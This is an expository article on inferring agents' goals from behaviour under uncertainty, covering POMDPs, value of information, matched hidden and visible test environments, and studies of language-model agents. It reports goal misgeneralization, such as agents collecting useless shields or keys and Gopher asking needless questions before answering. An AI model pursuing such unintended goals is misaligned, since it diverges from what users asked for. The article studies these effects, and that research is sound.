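# Controlling an agent's uncertainty when inferring its goals from its behaviour

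## Why uncertainty makes an agent's goals hard to read

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Economists do this when they estimate preferences from purchases, and psychologists study how people infer one another's goals. Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm reconstructs the reward function an agent appears to maximise. The agent may be a person, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model that uses tools to work on a task.

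Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is difficult because agents act on what they believe as well as on what they want. Someone who opens a drawer may want what is in it, or may be looking for keys that are actually on the table. An observer can't tell which from the action alone. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by controlling what the agent knows before it acts. If the person can see the keys on the table and opens the drawer anyway, looking for the keys no longer explains the action.

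### Running a model of choice backwards

Most formal treatments of goal inference start from a forward model, which gives the probability that an agent takes action $a$ when it has goal $g$ and belief $b$. Belief here means the probabilities that the agent assigns, explicitly or in effect, to the possible states of its surroundings. A common form, which *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes with costs in place of values, is

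$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(b,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(b,a'))}$$

$Q_g(b,a)$ is the total payoff that the agent can expect, given what it believes, if it takes $a$ now and pursues $g$ sensibly afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action: at $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always takes the top option. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. An observer who sees $a$ then applies Bayes's rule:

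$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(g, b)$$

An observer who sees an agent make a choice has to infer both what the agent believes and what it wants from that one observation. Suppose there is an apple behind one of two closed doors. The apple is red if it is behind the left door and green if it is behind the right. The agent opens the left door. It may like both colours equally and think the apple is twice as likely to be on the left. Or it may think both doors are equally likely and like red apples twice as much as green ones. In both cases the expected payoff on the left is twice that on the right, so the observer cannot tell from the choice which explanation is correct.

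Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, observes that probabilities and utilities enter the calculation only as products, so choices reveal the products but not the separate probabilities and utilities. His remedy is to vary the probabilities. He imagines a sailor in Bermuda who plans to cross to the Azores as a storm builds. A decision theorist who records the sailor's bets cannot separate how likely he thinks he is to lose the mast from how much he would mind losing it. But tomorrow's forecast will change the odds of meeting the storm, and a volunteer crew would change the odds of losing the mast in it. The sailor's preferences over plans that use both the forecast and the crew do separate probability from utility. The method assumes that the forecast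 changes what the sailor expects without changing what he wants. Drèze also acknowledges that his exact conditions will seldom hold in practice.

An agent's goals can also make its beliefs hard to read. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a local expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election, but who thinks that victory would be so disastrous that no winnings would matter to her if it happened. Anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it wrong. Baccelli argues that a complete solution to this problem has to use more than choices. Experimenters have a related reason to run a manipulation check, which separately measures whether a control changed the agent's belief as they intended.

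Even when an agent knows everything, perfect information about its optimal behaviour does not identify its reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from this known result and shows that, if the agent's objective includes a bonus for keeping its choices varied, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no amount of data on that policy can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended application.

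*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by letting the agent's competence vary as well. The paper calls whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, biases included, a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One can read the same policy as greedily maximising a reward, as minimising the opposite reward, or as a fixed habit that ignores reward. Observing the agent in more environments need not show which reading is correct, and preferring simple explanations does not either, since these degenerate readings are among the simplest.

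No experiment can infer a goal without assuming something about how well the agent pursues its goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a practical way to support this assumption with evidence, by collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows and learning from it how the agent turns rewards into actions. An experimenter choosing between two or three plausible goals also needs to assume much less than one trying to recover an unknown reward function.

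### Hidden states, beliefs and the value of information

A hidden state is a fact about the environment that affects outcomes and that the agent cannot currently observe. The standard model of sequential choice with hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six parts:

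- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$, and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent observes $o$ after $a$ has led to $s'$.

The agent's belief assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each state. After each action and observation, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

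$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

An action's immediate worth is its average reward over the states the agent might be in, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. For agents whose goals are unknown, *MMToM-QA* (2024) and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) make the reward depend on a goal as well, $R(s,a,g)$, and invert the model to infer the agent's goals and beliefs.

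Nothing in a POMDP marks an action as information-gathering. Every action has some effect on the world and some effect on what the agent knows, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out: a robot that stops to ask the way loses time, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that it has reached a dead end. To separate the two effects one has to ask how the agent would fare if it had to choose without the observation. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning a fact instead of before. For a fact that reveals the state completely,

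$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\max_{a} R(s,a) \;-\; \max_{a}\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a)$$

The agent picks the best action for each state in the left-hand term, but must pick one action for all of them in the right-hand term. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when a single action is best in every state the agent considers possible, however many there are. An agent that cares only about reward should learn the fact when its value exceeds the reward given up to learn it. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, an essay with simulations, traces the idea to the operations researcher Ronald Howard, who noted in 1966 that two equally random processes can have very different economic consequences.

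An epistemic action is one that an agent takes for what it reveals rather than for its direct payoff. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) contrasted these with pragmatic actions, which bring the agent physically closer to its goal. They found that players of the video game Tetris sometimes shifted a falling piece to one side and then back, which didn't advance the game but improved the player's grasp of it. Their definition covers actions that save memory or mental calculation as well as those that gather hidden facts.

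Epistemic actions are easiest to recognise when they lead the agent away from its goal. One simulation in *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* places an agent at the top of a small maze, between two possible goals. The true goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 10, and only the square at the bottom reveals which goal is the true one. The agent walks down, looks, and walks back up. Its two downward steps bring no more direct reward than the next-best moves, only a higher value of information. In a different grid, the agent learns whether a corner is the goal by stepping on it. The informative moves there are also the rewarding ones, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which moves are epistemic.

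A short episode can mislead an observer about an agent's goals. In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, one door hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. At even odds, the expected value of opening a door is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one sound from the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but the expected value of opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it listens again. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by two, or by five if listening is only 65% accurate. An agent that starts from even odds with exactly two moves listens twice and opens nothing. The second listen has no epistemic value, because no choice remains for it to inform; the agent listens because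 that action has the smallest expected penalty. An observer who tallied these actions might conclude that the agent likes listening, even though the only reward is behind a door.

People have some skill at reading epistemic actions. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking an opaque box to find out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people then watched the silent videos and judged which question each volunteer was trying to answer. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 64% of the time when the box held the same objects in both rounds. In a further experiment, 75% of observers spontaneously explained the shaking as an attempt to find something out. But every volunteer was trying to find something out, so the experiments include no case in which that explanation would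 have been wrong. Croom and colleagues leave the contrast between epistemic and pragmatic goals to future work.

### The two-door example

A small example shows the contrast. An apple worth 10 points is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. A lamp beside the doors always shows correctly where the apple is, but looking at it loses the agent 1 point.

Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the likelier door. Opening that door at once is worth $10p$. Looking first guarantees the apple but reduces the reward by 1, so it is worth 9. The value of the lamp's information is $10 - 10p$, and an agent that wants the apple should look when this exceeds 1, or equivalently when $p$ is below 0.9.

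A second agent, the lamp-lover, doesn't care about apples but likes the light. If seeing the light is worth 3 to it, or 2 after subtracting the 1 it loses by stopping there, it stops at the lamp whatever it believes about the doors.

| Belief in the likelier door ($p$) | Worth of opening at once | Worth of looking first | Value of information | Apple-seeker | Lamp-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
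| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | looks | looks |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 | 2 | looks | looks |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | indifferent | looks |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 | opens at once | looks |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | opens at once | looks |

At $p = 0.5$, both agents visit the lamp. An observer who sees only that visit could not tell them apart even after a thousand trials, because both agents would visit the lamp every time. If the agent is told where the apple is and believes it, the apple-seeker goes straight to the door, because doing so is worth 10 and stopping at the lamp first is worth 9. The lamp-lover still visits the lamp.

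A control on uncertainty changes the situation so that rival hypotheses about the agent's goal predict different actions. One way is to fix the agent's belief by telling it where the apple is. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) shows that if the agent is assumed to know the environment perfectly, its belief equals the true state, and the separate terms for belief drop out of the inference. If the observer also knows the state, the goal is the only unknown left. Another way is to leave the agent ignorant but remove the value of information. If the agent may open both doors without penalty, an apple-seeker has no reason to use the lamp, even though it still does not know where the apple is.

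How much the test shows depends on how much value the agent loses by stopping at the lamp. Suppose an agent wants the apple and also values the light itself at $\ell$. When it knows where the apple is, stopping at the lamp first is worth $9 + \ell$ and going straight to the apple is worth 10, so it stops only if $\ell$ is greater than 1. An agent that walks past the lamp may therefore still like the light a little.

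The choice of control also matters, because an agent can value information for its own sake without caring about lamps. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal theory in which an agent's objective contains both extrinsic value, which corresponds to ordinary reward, and intrinsic value, which is the information the agent expects to gain about the world. If such an agent is told where the apple is, the lamp has nothing left to reveal, so the agent walks past it just as the apple-seeker does and its curiosity goes undetected. A lamp that showed an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of a ball in a sealed box, could attract the curious agent but would not attract the apple-seeker.

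### Uncertainty about the state, the rules and the task

So far the agent has been uncertain only about the apple's location, which is a kind of uncertainty about the state. Such uncertainty may come from poor perception, as when a robot's sensor can't reliably tell neighbouring positions apart, or from a fact the agent can't observe until it reaches the right spot.

An agent can also be unsure how the environment works. It may know that the apple is on the left but not whether the left handle opens the left door. If it tries a handle and lets go, an observer who considers only apples and lamps will misread the attempt. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies people who control a simulated vehicle, such as a lunar lander, with mistaken ideas about how it responds. A user who steers off course may want to land elsewhere, or may misjudge what the controls do. The method estimates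 the rules that the user seems to have in mind, but several sets of imagined rules can explain the same steering equally well. With data from only one task, any behaviour can be made to look sensible by assuming that the user expected every action to lead to the most rewarding next state. Observing several tasks reduces this ambiguity, as does assuming that the imagined rules resemble the real ones. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) goes further and jointly estimates an agent's rewards, beliefs and possibly wrong assumptions about its task.

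Uncertainty about the task is uncertainty about what counts as success. Suppose the agent knows where the apple is and how the doors work, but suspects that the experimenter also wants the lamp checked. Let $r$ be the probability it assigns to this, and suppose that skipping a required check makes the trial worthless. Going straight to the apple is then worth $10(1 - r)$, and stopping at the lamp first is worth 9 either way, so the agent stops whenever $r$ is above 0.1. An agent that wants only the apple will therefore behave like one that values the lamp if it thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that the check is required.

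A mathematical model can treat all of this as a single hidden state by adding the unknown rule or goal to the things the agent cannot see. Experimenters still have to distinguish the cases because different remedies work on them. For example, glass doors let the agent see where the apple is, but not whether the handles are crossed or what the experimenter wants.

Randomness in action selection is different from uncertainty, since an agent with no doubts can still act at random. The formula for noisy rationality represents this randomness with $\beta$, separately from the agent's belief. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and an apple-seeker knows where the apple is. If looking is worth 9 and the correct door 10, the formula gives a 27% chance that the agent looks anyway. The lamp-lover with the same $\beta$ looks 79% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one visit to the lamp should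 assign about 75% probability to the lamp-lover, and about 90% after a second visit in an independent trial. At $\beta = 5$, the informed apple-seeker looks less than 1% of the time, so a single visit is nearly decisive evidence for the lamp-lover.

Noise of this kind therefore makes the test less precise but still usable, provided the variation really is random. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that an inference which treats a repeated mistake as random error will go wrong. Some agents also vary their choices at random in order to learn, which is called random exploration. In directed exploration, the agent deliberately picks the option that has more to teach it. Randomness in the agent is also different from chance in the world. If one apple in ten is rotten and nothing reveals which, looking at the lamp won't help, and the agent's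 uncertainty about which apple is rotten gives it no reason to investigate.

Experimenters can include all the relevant state in the agent's input (full observability), tell it the hidden facts beforehand, or clarify its task. Or they can leave it uncertain and change what it must give up to get information, or how useful that information is. They can also reduce noise with deterministic evaluation, in which a trained agent always takes its top-ranked action.

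## Fully observable versions of a test environment

The simplest way to stop an agent from looking for hidden facts is to include them in its input. An experimenter copies a test environment that has hidden state, gives the agent the whole relevant state as input in the copy, and runs the same agent in both versions. Any trip that the agent makes only to learn a hidden fact should disappear in the fully observable version.

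### Building a matched pair

In the two-door example, the copy has glass doors, so the agent can see the apple from the start. The distances and payoffs are unchanged. The lamp has to stay so that the experimenter can find out whether the agent still wants to visit it.

When a test uses many layouts, the experimenter makes a visible copy of each hidden original and compares the two runs layout by layout, so that an awkward wall affects both equally. The distances are the same in both versions, but the best routes differ. An agent that can see the apple should go straight to it, while one that can't should go to the lamp first. The agent should therefore be judged against the shortest path in the visible version and against the best POMDP policy in the hidden one. Time limits need similar care, because a limit that is generous for an agent walking straight to the apple may be too short for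 one that has to look first.

| Hidden version | Visible version | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the lamp | Goes straight to the apple | The visits depended on the apple being out of sight, as they would if the agent was looking for it. |
| Visits the lamp | Visits the lamp | Finding the apple cannot be the reason in the visible version. The agent may like the lamp, follow a habit, or misread its input or its task. |
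| Opens a door at once | Goes straight to the apple | The agent seems to want the apple but does not use the lamp, perhaps because it does not know what the lamp is for. |
| Opens a door at once | Visits the lamp | The change of input has itself altered the agent's behaviour. |

Real agents are noisy, so the comparison is usually between rates. With $\beta = 1$, the apple-seeker looks at the lamp 96% of the time when the doors are opaque and equally likely, but only 27% of the time when it is informed, as found earlier. The lamp-lover looks at it 79% of the time in both cases. The hidden version alone would separate the two agents poorly, because both usually look at the lamp.

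### Visible grids and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran the fully observable half of such a comparison. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons in text before it answers. On each turn it received a small maze written out in symbols and moved one square up, down, left or right. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

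The paper gives three reasons for letting the model see the whole grid. First, the model observes the true state, so it needs no beliefs about hidden facts, and the experimenters can compute the best moves with a standard search algorithm. Second, full observability removes the need to remember, to update beliefs from unclear observations, and to trade off exploring against collecting reward, any of which might otherwise explain an odd move. The third reason was practical, since language models did badly when part of the grid was hidden.

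The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side, and wall density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze with no loops) in steps of 0.2. Each combination of size and density had ten random grids, for 300 in total, and the model ran each grid ten times. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. A third of the moves in those mazes were mistakes, even though every square was visible. If some squares had been hidden, an observer could easily have taken the same moves for exploration.

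Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model was responding to the task or to incidental features of a grid. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, its wall density and the length of the shortest path. None made a statistically significant difference to any measure, and the estimated effects on success and accuracy were small. This is encouraging for anyone building matched pairs, since incidental differences in layout seem to do little harm. But the transformed grids were all fully visible and used the same notation, so they can't show how the model would respond to a notation that hides some of the squares.

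The same researchers then added a key. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch the key first. It reached the goal in every run. In a second set, they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In a third set, each grid had two equally short paths, with the key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

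Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. About 97% of moves in the second set were optimal, so the 75% describes a small number of moves. Its meaning also depends on where the keys were. If the goal is to the lower right of the agent and the key is to the upper left, then in an open grid every wrong move is towards the key, whether or not the key attracts the agent. The natural baseline is how often the same agent steps towards that square when it is empty. For the third set, Arghal and colleagues did run matched grids without the key. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The 67.3% is better evidence of attraction to the key, because an agent with no preference between the paths would pick up the key about half the time. Taking the key there has no disadvantage for the agent, so even a very weak attraction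 could determine which path it takes. In the second set, the agent usually had to leave the shortest path to get the key, and it mostly stayed on the path.

Hidden state cannot explain the model's attraction to the key, since every square was visible, the grid contained no door, and picking up the key revealed nothing. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association. Another possible explanation is uncertainty about the task, which visible squares do not remove. The researchers told the model that the environment might include doors and keys, explained how keys open doors, stressed that it must pick up the key before opening a door, and reported on every turn whether it was carrying one. The model therefore had some reason to think the key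 mattered, even with no door in sight. It may also misread the grid, since probes of its internal activations recovered only a coarse map. Or it may value keys as the lamp-lover values light.

Some of these explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes one thing at a time. Giving the key a neutral name and symbol but keeping the passage about doors should weaken any association with the idea of a key. Deleting the passage but keeping the name should remove the doubt about the task.

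Researchers who train an agent themselves can trace an attraction of this kind to its source. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a fully visible grid with apples, monsters and shields. Agents gained 1 point for an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster, and shields were useful only for destroying monsters. Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. All the agents could see the whole grid, so the difference came from the situations they had trained in. Arghal and colleagues had no comparison model trained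 without exposure to keys in games, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

### The version covered in fog

Arghal and colleagues had also planned a partially observable version, in which fog covered most of the grid. The model saw only squares within three of its own, and walls blocked its view. Once it had seen a square, that square stayed visible for the rest of the run. The model also received its past positions and moves and the whole earlier conversation. The researchers planned to repeat the same sizes, densities and transformations.

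They gave this up after initial tests. GPT-OSS-20B returned to places it had already explored, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to high did not help, and neither did including its earlier reasoning in the conversation. It reasoned almost entirely about the next step from its current square and rarely about its earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. The authors suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems and that practice in mathematics and programming does not carry over to mazes. They do not report failure rates.

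Suppose they had gone ahead and found many detours in the fog and few in the open. The matched-pair design predicts this pattern for an agent that makes detours to gather information, but an agent that loses track of where it has been would also produce it, because it needs its memory only in the fog. The two explanations differ in the individual moves they predict. Seen squares stay visible, so walking back into a corridor whose end is already in view reveals nothing and is not an epistemic action in the sense of a search for hidden facts. A researcher could separately count the moves that might uncover a new square. Even then, a poor explorer may uncover new squares by accident and miss the informative ones while trying to reach them.

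The same difficulty arises in other environments. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested language models on grids where they observed only their own coordinates, and found that they used memory poorly and explored the same places repeatedly, even with explicit instructions. A reinforcement learning agent eventually solved the same grids. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) marks unknown squares with question marks and sets exploration and navigation as separate tasks. In the exploration task, the model only has to uncover the whole map. Agents could be required to pass a test like this before a matched-pair experiment, because if an agent can't uncover a map when that is its whole task, its detours can't show what else it wants.

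### Asking about what is already known

In conversation, asking the user a question corresponds to a trip to the lamp, and a request that already contains everything the agent needs corresponds to glass doors. If the agent asks a question even then, it cannot be doing so to get missing information.

The best-known case is a 2022 experiment by Shah and colleagues on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt described a computer system that asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates a simple expression. Ten example dialogues followed, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$. In every example, the computer asked for each value in turn and then gave the answer. The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number.

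The model generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, although the examples had contained neither case. When there were no unknowns, it asked needless questions. Given $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?", and when the user answered 6, it gave the correct total, 8. Shah and colleagues describe the model as pursuing an unintended goal of questioning the user at least once before answering. They define behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, which requires neither desire nor an internal representation of the goal.

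There are at least two other explanations of what Gopher was trying to do, in a richer sense of "trying". The model may have been copying the form of the dialogues. If it had copied the whole form, with two questions and then an answer, it would have gone wrong with one unknown and with three, and it would have asked about both numbers in $6 + 2$. In the published transcripts it asks about one number and then answers. It may instead have copied a looser pattern, that the first reply is always a question, which holds in all ten examples. Someone who started with a uniform prior over how often such dialogues open with a question, and then saw ten out of ten do so, would put the chance for the next one at 11/12. On this reading the model is making a reasonable guess about what the prompt calls for, although the description at the top of the prompt suggests otherwise.

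The model's competence is evidence against the remaining explanation, that it broke down simply because the input was unfamiliar. It formed a proper question, chose a number that was in the expression, and did the sum correctly afterwards. It also coped with expressions with one and three unknowns, which were unfamiliar too, but those only changed how many questions it had to ask. An expression with no unknowns required a kind of first reply that none of the examples contained. Unfamiliarity may explain why the model followed the pattern rather than the instructions, but not why it asked the question.

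The experiment cannot distinguish a goal of asking at least once from a habit of opening with a question, because both would produce the same words. Adding an example with no unknowns would not help much. If Gopher had such a goal, the goal came from the ten examples, so a new example should change it as readily as the habit. A better test would leave the examples alone and change what counts as asking, for instance by requiring the model to send questions through a separate form. The model should then use the form if it has a goal of asking, but not if it only has a habit of beginning replies with "What's".

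Later models rarely ask needless questions about complete mathematics problems. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either a premise or the goal from well-defined problems and gave both versions to five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. The models asked for clarification on at most 2.5% of the complete problems from one collection and 2% to 8% of those from another. Their main error was failing to ask when information was missing. They asked about roughly a quarter of the incomplete problems when the prompt contained only the problem, and about half when it invited questions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, had already found with 200 pairs of trivia questions that the models of the time seldom asked when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which pairs situations where an agent should ask with variants where it should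 act, cites a bias towards asking too little across ten models.

Training can bring the needless questions back. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on dialogues that began with incomplete queries, rewarding it for asking about the missing details and penalising it for answering early. Before this training, the model answered every clear task in a separate benchmark directly, but afterwards it did so only 62.5% of the time. A second version, trained on queries containing false claims, did so 50% of the time. This closely parallels the Gopher result, where the model had also practised only on cases where a question was appropriate. The evidence is thin, though, because every rate that Zhao and colleagues report for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests a very small set of tasks.

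Their figures for larger models also need careful interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 asked no redundant questions on the queries with missing details, but they had few chances to do so. A question counts as redundant there only once the model has obtained every missing detail, and each model had done that in only about 12% of the dialogues in which it gave an answer. The clear tasks are a fairer test, and both models answered all of those directly.

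*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) also matches each of 112 fully specified data science tasks with an ambiguous copy. In one original, the agent must predict a column called "count". In the copy, that column has a meaningless name, there is a decoy column with the same spread of values, and the instructions say only to predict "value". The agent could ask one question before starting. Under a permissive prompt, the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often asked about fully specified tasks too. Under a conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous tasks of this type and none of the fully specified ones. On another type of task, where the copy left out how the work would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked under the conservative prompt.

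What the models asked about matters as much as how often they asked. *LHAW* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary when the task already states the answer, as with "What's 6?" Some of the questions that Stoisser and colleagues collected were like this. But 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions about which column to predict concerned style preferences. The matched pair fixes only the facts that its designers thought of, and fully specifying the column and the scoring still leaves the user's taste unknown. An agent that asks about style may therefore be looking for something that really is hidden from it.

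Models' questions also depend on the prompt, which makes a settled goal of asking less likely. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), models scored possible questions by how much new information they would bring. For questions close to something the user had already confirmed, one model's average score was 0.26 when the prompt mentioned repetition and 0.89 when it did not. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to help. An experimenter who finds needless questions should therefore vary the wording of the prompt before attributing them to a goal.

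### What else changes when everything becomes visible

A visible copy changes what the agent can know, but it may also be a kind of input the agent has never met. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order but got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down. An agent trained in fog may likewise stop visiting the lamp when it first sees a complete map because the unfamiliar input confuses it. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the visits were a search for information. Training the agent on both versions removes this problem. With language models, the foggy version may be the unfamiliar one, if Arghal and colleagues are right about why their models failed.

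The visible copy is also easier, and an agent makes fewer mistakes of every kind in an easier task. To account for this, the experimenter can place a plain post as far out of the way as the lamp and compare how often the agent stops at each. Suppose the agent stops at the lamp in 30% of foggy runs and 5% of visible ones, and at the post in 28% and 4%. The drops are 25 and 24 percentage points, so nearly all of the drop at the lamp comes from the difference in difficulty. The drop at the lamp would be evidence that the agent went there for information only if it were much larger than the drop at the post.

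Finally, the two inputs may trigger different learned routines. An agent may trace a route when given a complete map but search when the map is partly covered, whether or not searching is worthwhile. The instructions can have a similar effect. Arghal and colleagues told the model in the prompt for their visible grids that it had full observability, which would be false in a foggy version. A third version of the environment can help test for these effects by placing fog only on squares that have no bearing on the best route, with the agent aware of this. The input then looks like the hidden version, but the agent has nothing useful to discover. If it still makes its detours, the look of the fog is probably causing them. If it stops, as it did when it could see everything, there is a much stronger case that it made the detours to gain useful information.

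## Uncertainty that remains when everything is visible

Glass doors help only an agent that can interpret what it sees. Suppose the experimenter keeps the doors opaque and adds a diagram to the agent's input that always marks the apple's position correctly. The input now contains all the relevant state, so the environment is fully observable. But the agent learned to read diagrams from a few examples, and it misreads one new diagram in five. If it allows for this, it is only 80% sure which door the apple is behind, so an apple-seeker should still look at the lamp, as before.

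Comparing the hidden and visible versions therefore doesn't always reveal the agent's goal. An agent that visits the lamp in both may still be looking for the apple if it has reason to doubt its own reading of the visible version.

### The zookeeper and the epistemic POMDP

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) introduces the problem with a robot that has to find the otter enclosure in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of all the habitats, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow an image of a hand-drawn map that identifies the enclosure unambiguously. The robot has trained in a limited number of zoos, where it could learn to read every map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning trains it to follow the map. The map of a new zoo is just as complete, but the robot will sometimes misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of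 new maps correctly, peeking is the better choice, and is a rational epistemic action even though the robot's input already identifies the enclosure.

Let $M$ be a complete description of how the environment works, including the rule that connects maps to enclosures. Each $M$ is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see. Let $D$ be everything the agent can learn in training about the zoos it practised in. Many $M$ fit $D$ equally well, because they are identical for the practice zoos and differ for the others. Given a prior $P(M)$, Bayes's rule gives a posterior, $P(M \mid D)$, that is spread over all of them.

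Ghosh and colleagues then treat each test episode as if someone drew one $M$ from this posterior and kept it fixed until the episode ended. The agent sees the ordinary state $s$ but not which $M$ it is in. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, and only its second half is visible:

$$T\big((M,s),a,(M',s')\big) = \mathbf{1}[M'=M]\;T_M(s,a,s'), \qquad R\big((M,s),a\big) = R_M(s,a)$$

This is a POMDP in the sense defined earlier, with the identity of the environment as its hidden state. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in $M$, its expected reward in the epistemic POMDP is

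$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

They prove that this equals the policy's expected reward at test time if the prior is correct. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best way to act in new situations, given what the agent learned in training. This policy generally needs memory, because each step provides evidence about $M$.

An action can be best under this uncertainty even if it would be a mistake in every environment the agent considers possible. One proof of this uses two equally likely environments and three actions. Staying put earns nothing in either environment. One switch earns 1 per step in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and the other switch does the reverse. An agent that knew its environment would never stay put, but one that doesn't know and can't remember earlier steps always should, because either switch loses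 half a point per step on average. An agent with memory could do better over a long episode by trying one switch, learning from the result which environment it is in, and then earning 1 on every later step. Two agents with the same goal and the same initial uncertainty can therefore behave differently because only one has memory, and the one with memory starts with an action that loses points on average.

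### Repeated guesses at one image

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees an image and names a category. A correct answer earns 0 points and ends the episode. A wrong answer loses 1 point, and the agent must guess again about the same image, up to 20 guesses in total. The image determines the label, so the task is fully observable.

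A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest-valued one, was trained to label images using a set of 10,000. On a new image, the trained agent either guesses correctly at once or repeats its first wrong label until time runs out. A lack of exploration during training can't explain this, because the agent's stored experience included every possible guess about every training image. The agent repeats its guess because its input is the same image each time and it has no memory of having been wrong.

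The researchers compared this agent with two hand-designed variants. One follows the DQN for the first guess and, if that is wrong, guesses at random. The other tries labels from most to least likely, as rated by a separately trained classifier, and never repeats one. All three performed equally well on the training images, but both variants did better than the DQN on new ones.

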